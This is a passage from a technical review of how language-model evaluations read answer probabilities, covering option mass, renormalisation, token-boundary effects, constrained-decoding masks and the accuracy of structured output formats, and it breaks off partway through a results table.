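These models are old, and disagreement fell as model size increased in the Llama-2 family. But some later models also tend to begin their answers with something other than a letter. Cappelletti and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's most probable first token was a valid option letter on only 2.4% of SciQ questions, but the most probable of the letters was correct 97.1% of the time. The ranking of the letters by probability can evidently be informative even when the model is about to write something else.

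The opposite problem is harder to spot because the option mass may be high even when the evaluator records the wrong answer. For example, the reply "A possible answer could be C" starts with a valid letter, so the evaluator records A instead of C.

### A model that answers a different question first

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, describe a case in which option mass was low and the score was useless. They gave a model a short note about a passage and a multiple-choice question on that passage. The model had to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer correctly if they saw only the note. The allowed answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The evaluator read the probabilities of these five numbers at the start of the reply, renormalised them and took the weighted average as the forecast.

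The quoted question still included its own instruction, "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D," and the request for a forecast came after it. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the token "A" a probability that rounds to 1.0 and the five numbers a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹². When Guo and colleagues let the model continue, it wrote "A" and then "50" on the next line. The model was answering the quoted question before making the forecast, so the evaluator was looking for the forecast one line too early.

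Across 120 such prompts, the most probable token was an answer letter in 118 and never the start of a permitted number. The median option mass was 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Half of the notes contained the right answer, which the model might have copied. The other half were about an unrelated passage, and a letter was still the most probable token in 58 of those 60 prompts.

To find the cause, Guo and colleagues deleted the quoted question's instruction and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They tested each model on 64 questions.

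| Model | Letter most probable, full prompt | Letter most probable, instruction deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 72% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 47% | 2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 98% | 50% |

The Qwen3 models still ranked a letter first for 67% to 89% of questions when the list of options was deleted but the instruction was kept, so the instruction matters more for these models than the lettered options do. Phi-3 stopped ranking letters first only when both the instruction and the options were removed.

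The next experiment tested whether the forecasts could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Each model wrote notes on 240 passages, answered a question about each passage using only those notes, and forecast whether its answer would be right. Averaged over the three Qwen3 models, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.493, no better than chance. Guo and colleagues then started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" and scored the same five numbers after those words. The average AUROC rose to 0.615, and the 95% interval for the gain was 0.045 to 0.199. For Llama-3-8B, AUROC rose from 0.523 to 0.604.

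The improved forecasts were still poor. Their Brier score on the Qwen3 models fell from 0.475 to 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 from always forecasting 0.5. High option mass did not guarantee the best ranking. Deleting the quoted instruction raised the median mass on the Qwen3 models above 0.9998, much as supplying the opening words did, but in a repeat of the experiment, deleting the instruction gave an AUROC of only 0.565, compared with 0.616 for supplying the opening words.

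Using the forecasts that the models wrote was no better, with an average AUROC of 0.536 across the Qwen3 models and Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.613 for the probabilities after the supplied opening. The written forecasts hardly varied. Qwen3-14B, for example, wrote 70 for 232 of the 240 passages. Written output shows which question the model is answering, but a probability read at the right place can contain finer information.

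### Why renormalising rescued one score and not the other

A similar fault affects P(True), the method in which a model judges its own answer. The lm-polygraph library includes a version and enables it in 23 of its 30 ready-made evaluation configurations. The prompt quotes the question and the model's answer, then asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". The library then takes the probability of the token "True" at the start of the reply, without renormalising.

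On 500 MMLU questions, Guo and colleagues found that the most probable token was a bare answer letter for 387 questions on Qwen3-4B, 496 on Qwen3-8B and all 500 on Qwen3-14B. Many of these letters were C or D, which cannot mean true or false here, so in those cases at least, the model was probably answering the exam question again. On TriviaQA, which has no lettered options, the models usually began with "(A" or "(B". These were valid answers to the true-or-false question, but the library looked for the word "True".

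The table gives the AUROC of four versions of the score, averaged over the three Qwen3 models.

| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Library default: probability of "True" | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| "True" renormalised against "False" at the same position | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| "A" renormalised against "B" after the supplied opening "The possible answer is (" | 0.632 | 0.868 |
| Library default, with the quoted question's instruction deleted | 0.587 | 0.731 |

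Renormalising worked about as well as supplying an opening, even though "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most about 10⁻⁷ on these models. In the formula above, the probability of "True" is *M*, the combined probability of "True" and "False", multiplied by *R*, the share of *M* that belongs to "True". Renormalising can work even when *M* is tiny because only *R* compares the two verdicts.

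A difference in *M* can reverse the ranking, as in the earlier example of "Paris" and "Sydney". With invented numbers, if a right answer has an *M* of 10⁻¹² and an *R* of 0.9, and a wrong answer has an *M* of 10⁻¹⁰ and an *R* of 0.3, the wrong answer scores higher. Dividing each score by its *M* restores the right order.

Something similar happened with Qwen3-4B on MMLU, where right answers tended to have a smaller *M*. Ranking answers by *M* alone gave an AUROC of 0.353, well below chance. This may be because the model was more certain of its answer letter on questions it got right, leaving less probability for other tokens. *R* alone had an AUROC of 0.674, but the library's score, which multiplies *R* by *M*, had an AUROC of only 0.423.

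The forecast of readers' success was renormalised from the beginning, so *M* did not affect it and the problem was in *R*. On the Qwen3 models, 10 was the most probable of the five numbers at the start of the reply for about 90% of passages, regardless of the note's content. Dividing by the option mass adds no information to the relative probabilities. Supplying the start of the reply and deleting the quoted instruction both helped because each changed those probabilities.

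Renormalising can also make the score worse. On MMLU with Llama-3-8B, *M* happened to be larger for right answers, and renormalising lowered the AUROC of the library's score from 0.659 to 0.618. Low option mass therefore indicates that something may be wrong, but finding out which score still works requires graded answers.

Guo and colleagues turned off the reasoning mode of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B for these tests. With the library's default settings, which leave it on, the answer step stopped after the marker that opens the model's reasoning. None of the 500 recorded outputs contained an answer, so none was correct.

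### The space before the letter

Even when the model is about to give a letter, the evaluator has to look up the right token. Most vocabularies have separate entries for "B" and " B", the same letter with a space in front. An evaluator can end the prompt with "Answer:" and look up " B", or end it with "Answer: " and look up "B", and both appear on the page as "Answer: B".

*Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) compared these choices on MMLU for 15 models. Every model was more accurate when the space was part of the letter's token, and the difference was statistically significant for all but two.

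| Model | Accuracy with "B" | Accuracy with " B" | ECE with "B" | ECE with " B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47% | 63.93% | 2.58% | 0.50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25% | 57.95% | 7.40% | 1.74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31% | 82.60% | 3.91% | 4.87% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93% | 83.24% | 1.10% | 0.72% |

The changes are small but enough to alter the ranking. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had the highest accuracy of the 15 models with the first method, and Qwen 2.5 72B had the highest with the second. Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy rose by over 11% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a text. Numbered options gave identical results with both methods because the software splits the space from the digit in each. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before answering, the difference in accuracy was no longer significant.

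This is probably because the tokenizer splits "Answer: B" in ordinary text into "Answer", ":" and " B", so a separate space followed by a letter is an unusual sequence. Low option mass alone cannot explain the result. Scaling all four probabilities equally would leave the chosen letter unchanged, so the ranking of the letters must have changed.

*Mind the Gap* recommends always keeping the space with the letter. That advice suits prompts that end in "Answer:", but not necessarily chat prompts, where the reply may begin on a new line. In a chat prompt for Qwen3-4B, Guo and colleagues found a median option mass of almost 1 for letters without a space and less than 10⁻¹¹ for letters with a space. The two versions gave the same answer on 96% of questions, and accuracy was 72.1% without the space and 69.6% with it. The evaluator should use whichever token the model would write next.

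### Letters in place of full labels

Letters are convenient because each one is usually a single token, whereas an answer such as "very positive" takes several and its score has to combine them. To measure the downside of using single tokens, Cook and Song gave models the same classification tasks twice, once with the full labels and once with a single-token identifier for each label. The averages below cover nine models and five datasets.

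| Method | Accuracy with full labels | Accuracy with identifiers | AUROC with full labels | AUROC with identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring only permitted labels, plain text | 0.723 | 0.667 | 0.763 | 0.758 |
| Scoring only permitted labels, JSON | 0.715 | 0.683 | 0.762 | 0.766 |
| Letting the model write the label, plain text | 0.724 | 0.671 | – | – |
| Letting the model write the label, JSON | 0.723 | 0.686 | – | – |

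With identifiers, accuracy fell by three to six percentage points, but AUROC hardly changed, meaning the models' confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well as before. Calibration got worse, with ECE in the plain-text scoring method rising from 0.223 to 0.256.

The loss was about as large when the models wrote their own replies, so reading probabilities at one position did not cause it. A more likely cause is having to match each identifier to its label, which must be harder with the 151 labels of the largest dataset than with four options. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, seems to have handled this step well, averaging 0.798 with identifiers in JSON and 0.802 with its best method for scoring full labels.

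These figures do not transfer directly to factual questions. Cook and Song's tasks include sorting customer requests by purpose, newsgroup posts by topic and sentences by sentiment. Cook and Song point out that such tasks do not rely on recall, so a model's uncertainty reflects how hard the text is to classify. They also used only one prompt for each method and dataset. A model might lose less accuracy on a four-option quiz, or none.

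### Checks before using an option score

Low option mass is easy to detect without graded answers. The evaluator adds up the probabilities of the permitted options before renormalising and reports the median over all questions. Guo and colleagues treat a median below 0.5 as a warning, because on at least half of the questions the model will probably write something other than a permitted option. All nine models they tested with the forecasting prompt had medians below 0.5, and supplying the start of the reply raised all nine above it. If a service returns only the top 20 tokens, the total probability of the option letters among them is a minimum for the option mass, and adding all the unlisted probability gives a maximum.

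It also helps to look at the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. "The" suggests that the model is starting a sentence, a letter where the evaluator expects a number suggests that it is answering a different question, and a space suggests that the prompt is missing a space. Letting the model continue for a few words on a sample of questions can confirm what it is doing. This also reveals replies like "A possible answer could be C", which pass both of the other tests.

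The third check is that every option starts with a different token. G-Eval, which has models rate summaries from 1 to 5, uses a prompt that ends without a space. Putting a space before each number raised the option mass on Qwen3-4B from about 10⁻⁵ to 0.994. But the model's tokenizer treats that space as a separate token, so all five options then began with the same token and every summary received the same score. The evaluator should find each option's first token by encoding the option together with the full prompt. When Guo and colleagues encoded the options separately for Mistral-7B, the option mass appeared to be 0.45, but this was the probability of a space. The correct figure was about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

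Any repair, such as supplying the start of the reply, changes the position being read, so the evaluator has to repeat the same checks. If they pass, the evaluator is reading the model's choice among the options, but that choice may still be a poor guide to correctness. Müller and colleagues found that many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether or not it was right. For these models, option mass and reported confidence are both close to 1 on every question.

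## Enforcing a format by masking tokens

Comparing the probabilities of four letters works when the answer is a single token. For a JSON object or a name of several tokens, format enforcement has to restrict the model's choices at every step. Before each token, a program that tracks the format finds the tokens that could come next in a valid output. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero, and the software rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

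*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives a formal version of this rule. With *h* for all the text so far and *V(h)* for the set of permitted next tokens, the masked probability of a permitted token *v* is:

$$p_{\text{mask}}(v \mid h) = \frac{p(v \mid h)}{Z(h)}, \qquad Z(h) = \sum_{w \in V(h)} p(w \mid h)$$

Here *Z(h)* is the valid mass, the total probability the model gives to permitted next tokens. For a one-letter answer, it equals the option mass, and the rule is ordinary renormalisation.

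### How masking can reverse a preference

The mask permits any token that can lead to a valid output, however unlikely it is to do so. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Nicaragua, and the software permits only "San Juan" and "Managua", but the prompt doesn't mention these options. The model favors San José, the capital of Costa Rica, which isn't on the list. This example is invented and assumes that "Managua" splits into the tokens "Man" and "agua".

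| | "San" | "Man" | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability as the first token | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the model then completes a permitted answer | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Probability of the permitted answer | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Correct share among permitted answers | 16% | 84% | – |
| Share under masking | 62.5% | 37.5% | – |

Without a mask, the model would write "Managua" more than five times as often as "San Juan". The mask first removes the tokens that begin neither answer, which raises the probability of "San" from 50% to 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. After "San", the only permitted continuation is "Juan", so the mask raises its probability from 10% to 100%. The model therefore writes "San Juan" 62.5% of the time, even though it was the less likely of the two answers without the mask.

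For a complete valid output *y*, the masked probability is the original one divided by the valid mass at every step:

$$p_{\text{mask}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\prod_{t} Z(h_t)}$$

The divisor is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "San Juan" and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for "Managua". *AdapTrack* (2025) derives the same result as a ratio, showing that masking distorts the odds between two valid outputs whenever their divisors differ.

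The fixed opening of a JSON object contributes the same factors to every answer's divisor, so they cancel when comparing two answers that follow it. Inside a free-text field, nearly every token is permitted, so the valid mass usually stays close to 1. Reversals like this one are therefore mainly a risk when the format restricts answers to a list of multi-token options or imposes strict rules on length, characters or grammar.

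### Grammar-aligned decoding

Rejection sampling gives the correct shares. The tester lets the model answer without a mask, discards invalid outputs and keeps the first valid one. This takes about three attempts on average in the example, but would take about a billion if valid outputs had a combined probability of one in a billion.

In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed grammar-aligned decoding to get the same shares with less waste. As *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains, their method relies on the *expected future grammaticality* of a partial output, which is the probability that the model will go on to complete it validly. Writing this as *c*, the corrected probability of the next token is:

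$$\tilde{p}(v \mid h) \propto p(v \mid h) \times c(h, v)$$

In the example, *c* is 0.1 after "San" and 0.9 after "Man", which restores the shares of 16% and 84%. Computing *c* exactly would require considering every possible continuation, so Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts with estimates that are too high and lowers them as it finds errors. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes the procedure as drawing an output and, if it is invalid, removing its probability from all later draws. If the first draw is "San José", which has a probability of 0.45, removing it leaves 0.05 for answers that begin with "San", and "Man" becomes more likely than "San".

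One failure is enough here because a single error accounts for most of the probability of invalid output. The number of possible errors can grow exponentially with output length, and ASAp can remove each one only after encountering it. In such cases, it performs similarly to rejection sampling.

When the permitted answers form a short list, each answer's correct share of the probability can be computed directly. Cook and Song arrange the labels in a tree and compute each token's probability over the whole vocabulary before applying the mask. They then multiply the probabilities along each branch and rescale only once, over the complete answers.

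*GrammarRL* (2026) also tries to fix the problem through training. It rewards a model for outputs that are likely given the input and that make the input easy to reconstruct. This raised scores under masked decoding by an average of 9.8 points on three structured-generation tasks. However, training changes the model's weights, so any confidence measured afterwards is that of a different model from the one being studied.

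### A proof that masking cannot lower accuracy

Masking reversed the preference in the example, but it also raised the probability of the right answer from 27% to 37.5%. Much of the probability that moved to "San Juan" came from "San José", another wrong answer.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that this holds in general under certain conditions. They compare masked and unmasked answers with the same prompt, the same reasoning before the answer and the same expected format, and they assume that the mask permits the correct answer *y\**. Since no valid mass exceeds 1, dividing by it cannot lower a probability:

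$$p_{\text{mask}}(y^* \mid x, r) = \frac{p(y^* \mid x, r)}{\prod_{t} Z(h_t)} \geq p(y^* \mid x, r)$$

Here *r* is the reasoning. The probability strictly increases if the mask removes any token with a positive probability along the path to *y\**.

The proof assumes that answers are drawn at random, whereas most of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments take the most probable token at each step. The conclusion still holds with that method. If an unmasked output is correct and valid, every token in it is both permitted and the most probable, so masking leaves the output unchanged. The conclusion also holds when the reasoning is not fixed. If the model reasons inside the masked output, the division raises or preserves the probability of every valid combination of reasoning and answer, including all the correct ones.

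The result depends much more on how the grader treats answers in the wrong format. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if a program cannot extract it under the required format. In the Nicaragua example, suppose the 20% probability on other tokens always leads to sentences like "The capital is Managua", and the remaining 10% after "Man" leads to "Managua, Nicaragua". A person would accept both, so the unmasked model's accuracy would be 27% + 3% + 20% = 50%. Masking would then *lower* accuracy from 50% to 37.5%. This does not happen in the proof because the unmasked model gets credit for only 27%.

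Nguyen and colleagues apply the rule even to valid JSON inside a Markdown code fence, the marks that set off code in a chat reply. They acknowledge that this may seem harsh, but argue that a developer who would accept the fence should design a mask that permits it. This standard is sensible for software that has to read the output, but much less suitable for measuring what a model knows, because a code fence doesn't affect whether an answer is correct.

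A mask can also exclude the correct answer. A one-word limit excludes "New Delhi", and a list of element names might include "tungsten" but not "wolfram". Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but used a mask that permitted only ten other words, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 percentage points across the models, even though the researchers counted the alternative words as correct. A mask that permitted the two requested words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

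### Experiments with matched prompts

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten models on arithmetic word problems, competition mathematics and a task of joining the last letters of several names. These tests help separate the effects of different masks, although none of them measures factual recall.

A two-step procedure matches the proof most closely. One model reasons freely about the names, and a second extracts the answer from that reasoning, with or without a mask. For six Qwen models, masking raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points when the extracted answer was plain text and by 1.1 to 2.7 points when it was JSON. For some models, accuracy varied more with the prompt's wording than with masking.

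These masks enforced the format and required exactly four letters, one for each name. The table separates the two requirements in other versions of the same task. In some rows, the model reasons inside a JSON field, and in others it reasons freely and then answers in JSON.

| Model | Where it reasons | Format requested only | Format enforced | Four letters also enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | Inside JSON | 0% | 35.8% | 43.8% |
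| Qwen3.5-9B | Inside JSON | 23.1% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Inside JSON | 55.6% | 55.8% | 56.7% |
| Llama3-8B | Freely, before JSON | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Freely, before JSON | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |

Enforcing the format made a very large difference when a model tended to break it, and little or none otherwise. Gemma2-9B shows why the grading rule matters. On the arithmetic problems, it scored 0% without the mask, because only 0.2% of its JSON outputs were readable, and 86.7% with the mask. When it reasoned freely and gave only its final answer in JSON, it scored 82.9% without a mask, so it could do the arithmetic.

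The four-letter rule works differently because it provides information about the answer. For the names Selina, Tasha, Jarrod and Maddy, one model correctly listed the letters *a*, *a*, *d* and *y* but then wrote "aaday". Under the rule, it wrote "aady". In a factual test, requiring a four-digit year would similarly hint at the answer. A gain from such a rule is evidence of the hint's value and should not count as evidence that JSON itself is harmless. Whether requesting or enforcing JSON reduces accuracy more is a separate dispute.

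### Higher confidence without more knowledge

The division in the proof applies to every valid answer, including wrong ones. In the Nicaragua example, masking multiplies the probability of "Managua" by 1.4 and that of "San Juan" by 12.5. A developer who used the masked probability as confidence would assign the wrong answer 62.5% instead of 5%, even though masking adds no information about Nicaragua.

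Researchers sometimes interpret this effect as greater certainty. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026), which studies recommendations of software services, found that masking consistently lowered entropy, which is higher when probability is spread over more tokens. The paper describes this as a global reduction in uncertainty, but masking had only removed some of the alternatives. Masking can also raise entropy. If a model gives 90% to one invalid token and 5% to each of two valid ones, removing the invalid token leaves an even split, which has higher entropy.

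JSON can raise measured confidence in another way. When the mask permits only one token at a step, that token's probability after masking is 1. Suppose an output has nine such tokens and one answer token with a probability of 0.5. If confidence is the geometric mean over all ten tokens, it is 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.93. A longer field name could add more forced tokens and raise it further.

### Calibration with enforcement on and off

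Müller and colleagues compared the calibration of letter answers with and without a mask that permitted only A, B, C or D at the answer position. They tested base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models on four multiple-choice datasets. They plotted calibration for masked probabilities, renormalised unmasked probabilities and raw unmasked probabilities.

When the answer is a single letter, masking and renormalising must give the same confidence if the prompt is the same and the software returns the probabilities of all four letters. Renormalised and raw probabilities differed more, because raw probabilities also reflect option mass, the total probability the model gives to the four letters. Renormalising clearly improved the calibration of a 24-billion-parameter base version of Mistral Small.

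Even with the format enforced, many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, and most were worse calibrated than their base models. Among the reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral showed the same pattern, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread their probability more widely. Ranking the models by option mass would have given a different order. With the prompt used for these results, option mass averaged 0.99 for instruction-tuned models and 0.24 for base models.

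Enforcement mainly helped by producing more usable answers. Qwen3's reasoning model gave 6,242 invalid answers out of 25,316 without enforcement and 58 with it, although Müller and colleagues also raised the limit on reasoning length from 4,096 to 10,240 tokens. But masking also made the base version of Gemma 3 produce a valid letter every time, even though none of the four letters was among its 20 most probable tokens on any question without the mask. Müller and colleagues left this model out of their calibration results and warn that forcing a model to comply with a task it does not understand yields valid but meaningless answers.

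### Writing a draft before applying the mask

A mask can also affect confidence by forcing the model to continue from an opening it would rarely write. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model was asked "If 3(2x − 1) = 81, what is x?" and had to respond with a JSON object containing only an answer field. The model was much more likely to begin with ordinary words than with a brace, so the valid mass was near zero for the first few tokens. It answered 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct 14.

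In *draft-conditioned constrained decoding*, the model first writes an answer freely, then generates the JSON under a mask with that draft in its context. Because the draft already contains the reasoning and the answer, the model gives more probability to the tokens that the format requires. Counting only answers that were both correct and valid, average accuracy over six models and four datasets rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

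Reddy and colleagues measure the distortion from masking by adding up log(1/Z) across all steps. They derive that masking can lower accuracy by at most the square root of half this sum. This limit is of little use when the valid mass is low, since just three tokens with a valid mass of 0.5 give a limit above 1, or 100 percentage points. A low valid mass may also be harmless. If a model gives nearly all its probability to one answer but is unlikely to start with a brace, forcing the brace makes the sum large without necessarily changing the answer.

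They also compared token probabilities for Llama 3.2 3B on grade-school arithmetic. The mean was 0.393 under ordinary masking and 0.527 with a draft. They describe this as 39% higher confidence, though 0.527 is only 34% higher than 0.393. This result does not show better calibration. If the model were right 40% of the time in both cases, the lower mean would be closer to its accuracy. A higher mean also doesn't show whether right answers received more confidence than wrong ones.

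The two figures also measure different things. The first is the probability of an answer given the question, and Reddy and colleagues describe the second as the probability of the draft multiplied by that of the final answer given the draft. But they report the same mean, 0.527, for the final answer alone. Multiplying by the draft's probability would lower the mean unless nearly every draft had a probability close to 1, so it is unclear what the second figure represents.

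Confidence measured after a draft also needs careful interpretation because the model mostly has to copy an answer that is already in the context, and it might copy a wrong answer just as confidently. In the algebra example, the model gave 27 a probability of 0.46 without a draft, and gave 14 a probability of 1.0 after a draft that had reached 14. To measure confidence in the fact itself, one would have to measure it where the answer first appears in the draft, or compare several independent drafts.

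### Reading confidence again without the mask

Two recent papers use the mask when generating the answer but not when measuring confidence. After the model finishes, the software runs it once more over the prompt and the completed output, without generating new text, and records the unmasked probability of each token. The researcher uses these probabilities to calculate the answer's token confidence.

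In the Nicaragua example, "San Juan" has a probability of 0.05 on this second reading and "Managua" has 0.27. Each answer has two tokens, so the token confidences are 0.22 and 0.52. "San Juan", which masking favoured, now has the lower confidence, and a suitable threshold would flag it.

Dmitriev and Liba (2026), in *Native Association*, used this procedure with a model that describes players in sports broadcasts. They removed the mask to get the model's original probabilities rather than values rescaled over a few permitted tokens. The extra pass took about 10% as long as generating the description. When they kept only the half of the shirt numbers with the highest confidence, accuracy rose from 71% to 96%.

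Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested the procedure on questions in English. Gemma 2 2B answered in JSON with two fields, a short answer and a detailed one, and only the short answer counted. Token confidence had an AUROC of 0.80 when averaged over the short answer alone, but 0.64 when averaged over the whole output, where about four fifths of the tokens belonged to the JSON syntax or the detailed answer. Researchers therefore have to select the right tokens as well as remove the mask.

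Even with the right tokens, confidence was more useful for moderate accuracy targets than for strict ones. The model was right 81% of the time overall. A threshold that raised accuracy to 90% kept 71.8% of the answers, but one that raised it to 95% kept only 15.4%. About 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, where the answer appears in a passage the model can read, so these figures may not apply to facts it has to recall.

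Both results use unmasked probabilities throughout, so they do not show how much removing the mask improved the scores. Unmasked probabilities are also still split among different wordings of the same answer, as discussed earlier. The second reading does not undo the mask's effects on the output, because the mask has already determined which answer the model gave and the forced JSON opening is still part of the scoring context.

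## Accuracy under structured and short answer formats

Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether requiring a format makes a model's answers less accurate. Much of the disagreement comes from comparisons that changed several things at once, such as the prompt's wording, the mask and how much reasoning the model could write.

### An early study and a company's reply

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3-8B, under progressively stricter conditions:

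1. The model answered in ordinary text.
2. The model answered in ordinary text, then converted its answer to the required format.
3. The model answered directly in a format that the prompt requested, such as JSON.
4. The model answered in JSON mode, which the researchers treated as format enforcement.

On three reasoning tasks, ordinary text usually gave the highest accuracy and JSON mode the lowest. On four classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as the other conditions and sometimes better. It clearly raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on the task of choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevented mistakes in selecting one.

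JSON mode did especially badly on a task that required joining the last letters of several names. Every response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model had to answer before it could reason. The field order alone could explain the low accuracy, so this result is weak evidence that JSON itself is harmful.

Listing the JSON fields in the prompt also lowered accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 76.0% in ordinary text, 74.7% when the prompt asked only for JSON, and 49.3% when it also listed the fields. Almost all of its JSON was readable. For Claude 3 Haiku, listing the fields cut accuracy from 87.0% to 23.4%, but unreadable output probably explains most of that drop.

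In November 2024, .txt, a company that sells software for format enforcement, published a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*, which objects that the prompts were not equivalent. The prompt for ordinary text described how the final answer should look. A prompt for JSON mode told the model "You must use the tool", but did not name a tool, mention JSON or list any fields. Kurt then repeated the three reasoning tasks on Llama-3-8B with better prompts.

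| Task | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Joining last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

The criticism of the prompts is convincing, but the new results address a narrower question than the original study. In the last-letter task, the prompt requested JSON both with and without enforcement, so the comparison measures the effect of enforcing JSON but not of requesting it. Kurt's best score for ordinary text without enforcement was lower, at 66%, but that prompt also had different instructions.

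The small gain from enforcement may not come from the format either. Kurt's mask required an answer of exactly four letters, and Nguyen and colleagues' experiments showed that this rule reveals part of the solution. The task also has only 150 questions, so the gain from 73% to 77% is about six answers.

A third-party article, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (dylancastillo.co, 2024), calls the reply very compelling and agrees that the original study had major flaws, but its title still says that structured outputs can reduce performance. It also reports that Tam and colleagues kept their conclusion in an updated version of the study.

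### Separating the request from the enforcement

Lee and colleagues addressed this problem by testing the same prompt with and without a mask and comparing both results with freeform accuracy. Their prompts described the format, gave examples of it, or both. The drop from freeform accuracy to accuracy with the prompt alone is due to requesting the format, and any further drop with the mask is due to enforcing it.

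The study tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed models, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. It measured accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500), 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each (GPQA Diamond), and 500 multiple-choice logic puzzles from ZebraLogic. The format examples for MATH-500 put the reasoning before the answer, unlike in GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON. Lee and colleagues also gave credit for correct answers when the format was broken.

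For the open models, requesting a format with a full description and examples lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points. Adding the mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but lowered accuracy by a further 1.6 points. Of 72 combinations of model, test and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of these the effect was already present with the request alone. Richer prompts did not remove the loss of accuracy.

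Individual answers changed much more than these averages suggest. Under a format request, the open models gave wrong answers to 24.1% of the questions they had answered correctly in freeform. Average accuracy fell by only about four points, so many other answers must have changed from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

Right answers became wrong most often when the format made a response much shorter or much longer, with a rate above 40% at the extremes, and least often when the length hardly changed. Most formatted responses were shorter than the freeform ones, with a median difference of 162 tokens. The link between changes in length and lost accuracy is a correlation, and difficult questions may make both length and answers less stable. But it fits the idea that a format request lowers accuracy by changing how a model works towards its answer.

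### Reasoning before formatting

If so, letting the model work out its answer before it has to use the format should recover the lost accuracy. Lee and colleagues tried two ways of doing this.

In the two-step method, the model answers freely and then reformats its own answer. This raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points over answering directly in the format. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of the 72 combinations and fell significantly in two. Some models did better than in the original freeform condition, perhaps because the second step let them correct or complete an answer. The method roughly doubles the number of tokens.

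The other method enables a model's reasoning mode, in which it writes hidden reasoning before its visible response. This raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points, with 43 significant improvements and 11 significant losses. Part of the gain came from the extra reasoning, which can help freeform answers too. In a fairer comparison, with reasoning mode on in both conditions, accuracy with a required format was within three points of freeform accuracy for 16 of the 18 combinations of model and test.

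Reasoning mode does not always improve accuracy. It lowered olmo3-7b's freeform accuracy on ZebraLogic from 69.3% to 51.7%, possibly because a limit of 8,192 tokens cut off some of its reasoning. In a separate paper from the one on their masking experiments, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose a single-response alternative in which the model reasons freely until it writes a trigger token, which turns on the mask.

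Several closed models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a specific format, even without reasoning first. Requesting a format raised average accuracy by 2.5 points for GPT-5.4-nano, 1.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.5 for Grok 4.1 Fast, but lowered it by 5.2 points for the older GPT-5-nano. The largest gains were on ZebraLogic, where the required structure may have helped models solve the puzzles more systematically. Because the companies do not publish these models' weights or full training methods, Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether training on structured output explains the results.

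A model that handles one format well may still fail badly in another. GPT-5.4-nano stayed near its freeform accuracy with JSON enforced, but its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 59.4 points with XML enforced, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5-nano did not have this problem, so XML was not inherently too difficult.

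### What this suggests about recalling facts

Each test had 48 comparisons, covering six open models and four formats, with and without the mask. The effect was significant in 41 comparisons on MATH-500, 28 on ZebraLogic and only 7 on GPQA. This seems to suggest that formats interfere with reasoning much more than with knowledge.

However, GPQA has 198 questions and the other tests have 500 each, so, other things being equal, an effect on GPQA has to be about 1.6 times as large to be equally detectable. The average changes, calculated from Lee and colleagues' results for the six open models, differ less between the tests. The table gives all changes from freeform accuracy in percentage points.

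| Test | Significant comparisons | All formats, request only | All formats, with enforcement | JSON, request only | JSON, with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 41 of 48 | −6.1 | −8.2 | −6.6 | −11.0 |
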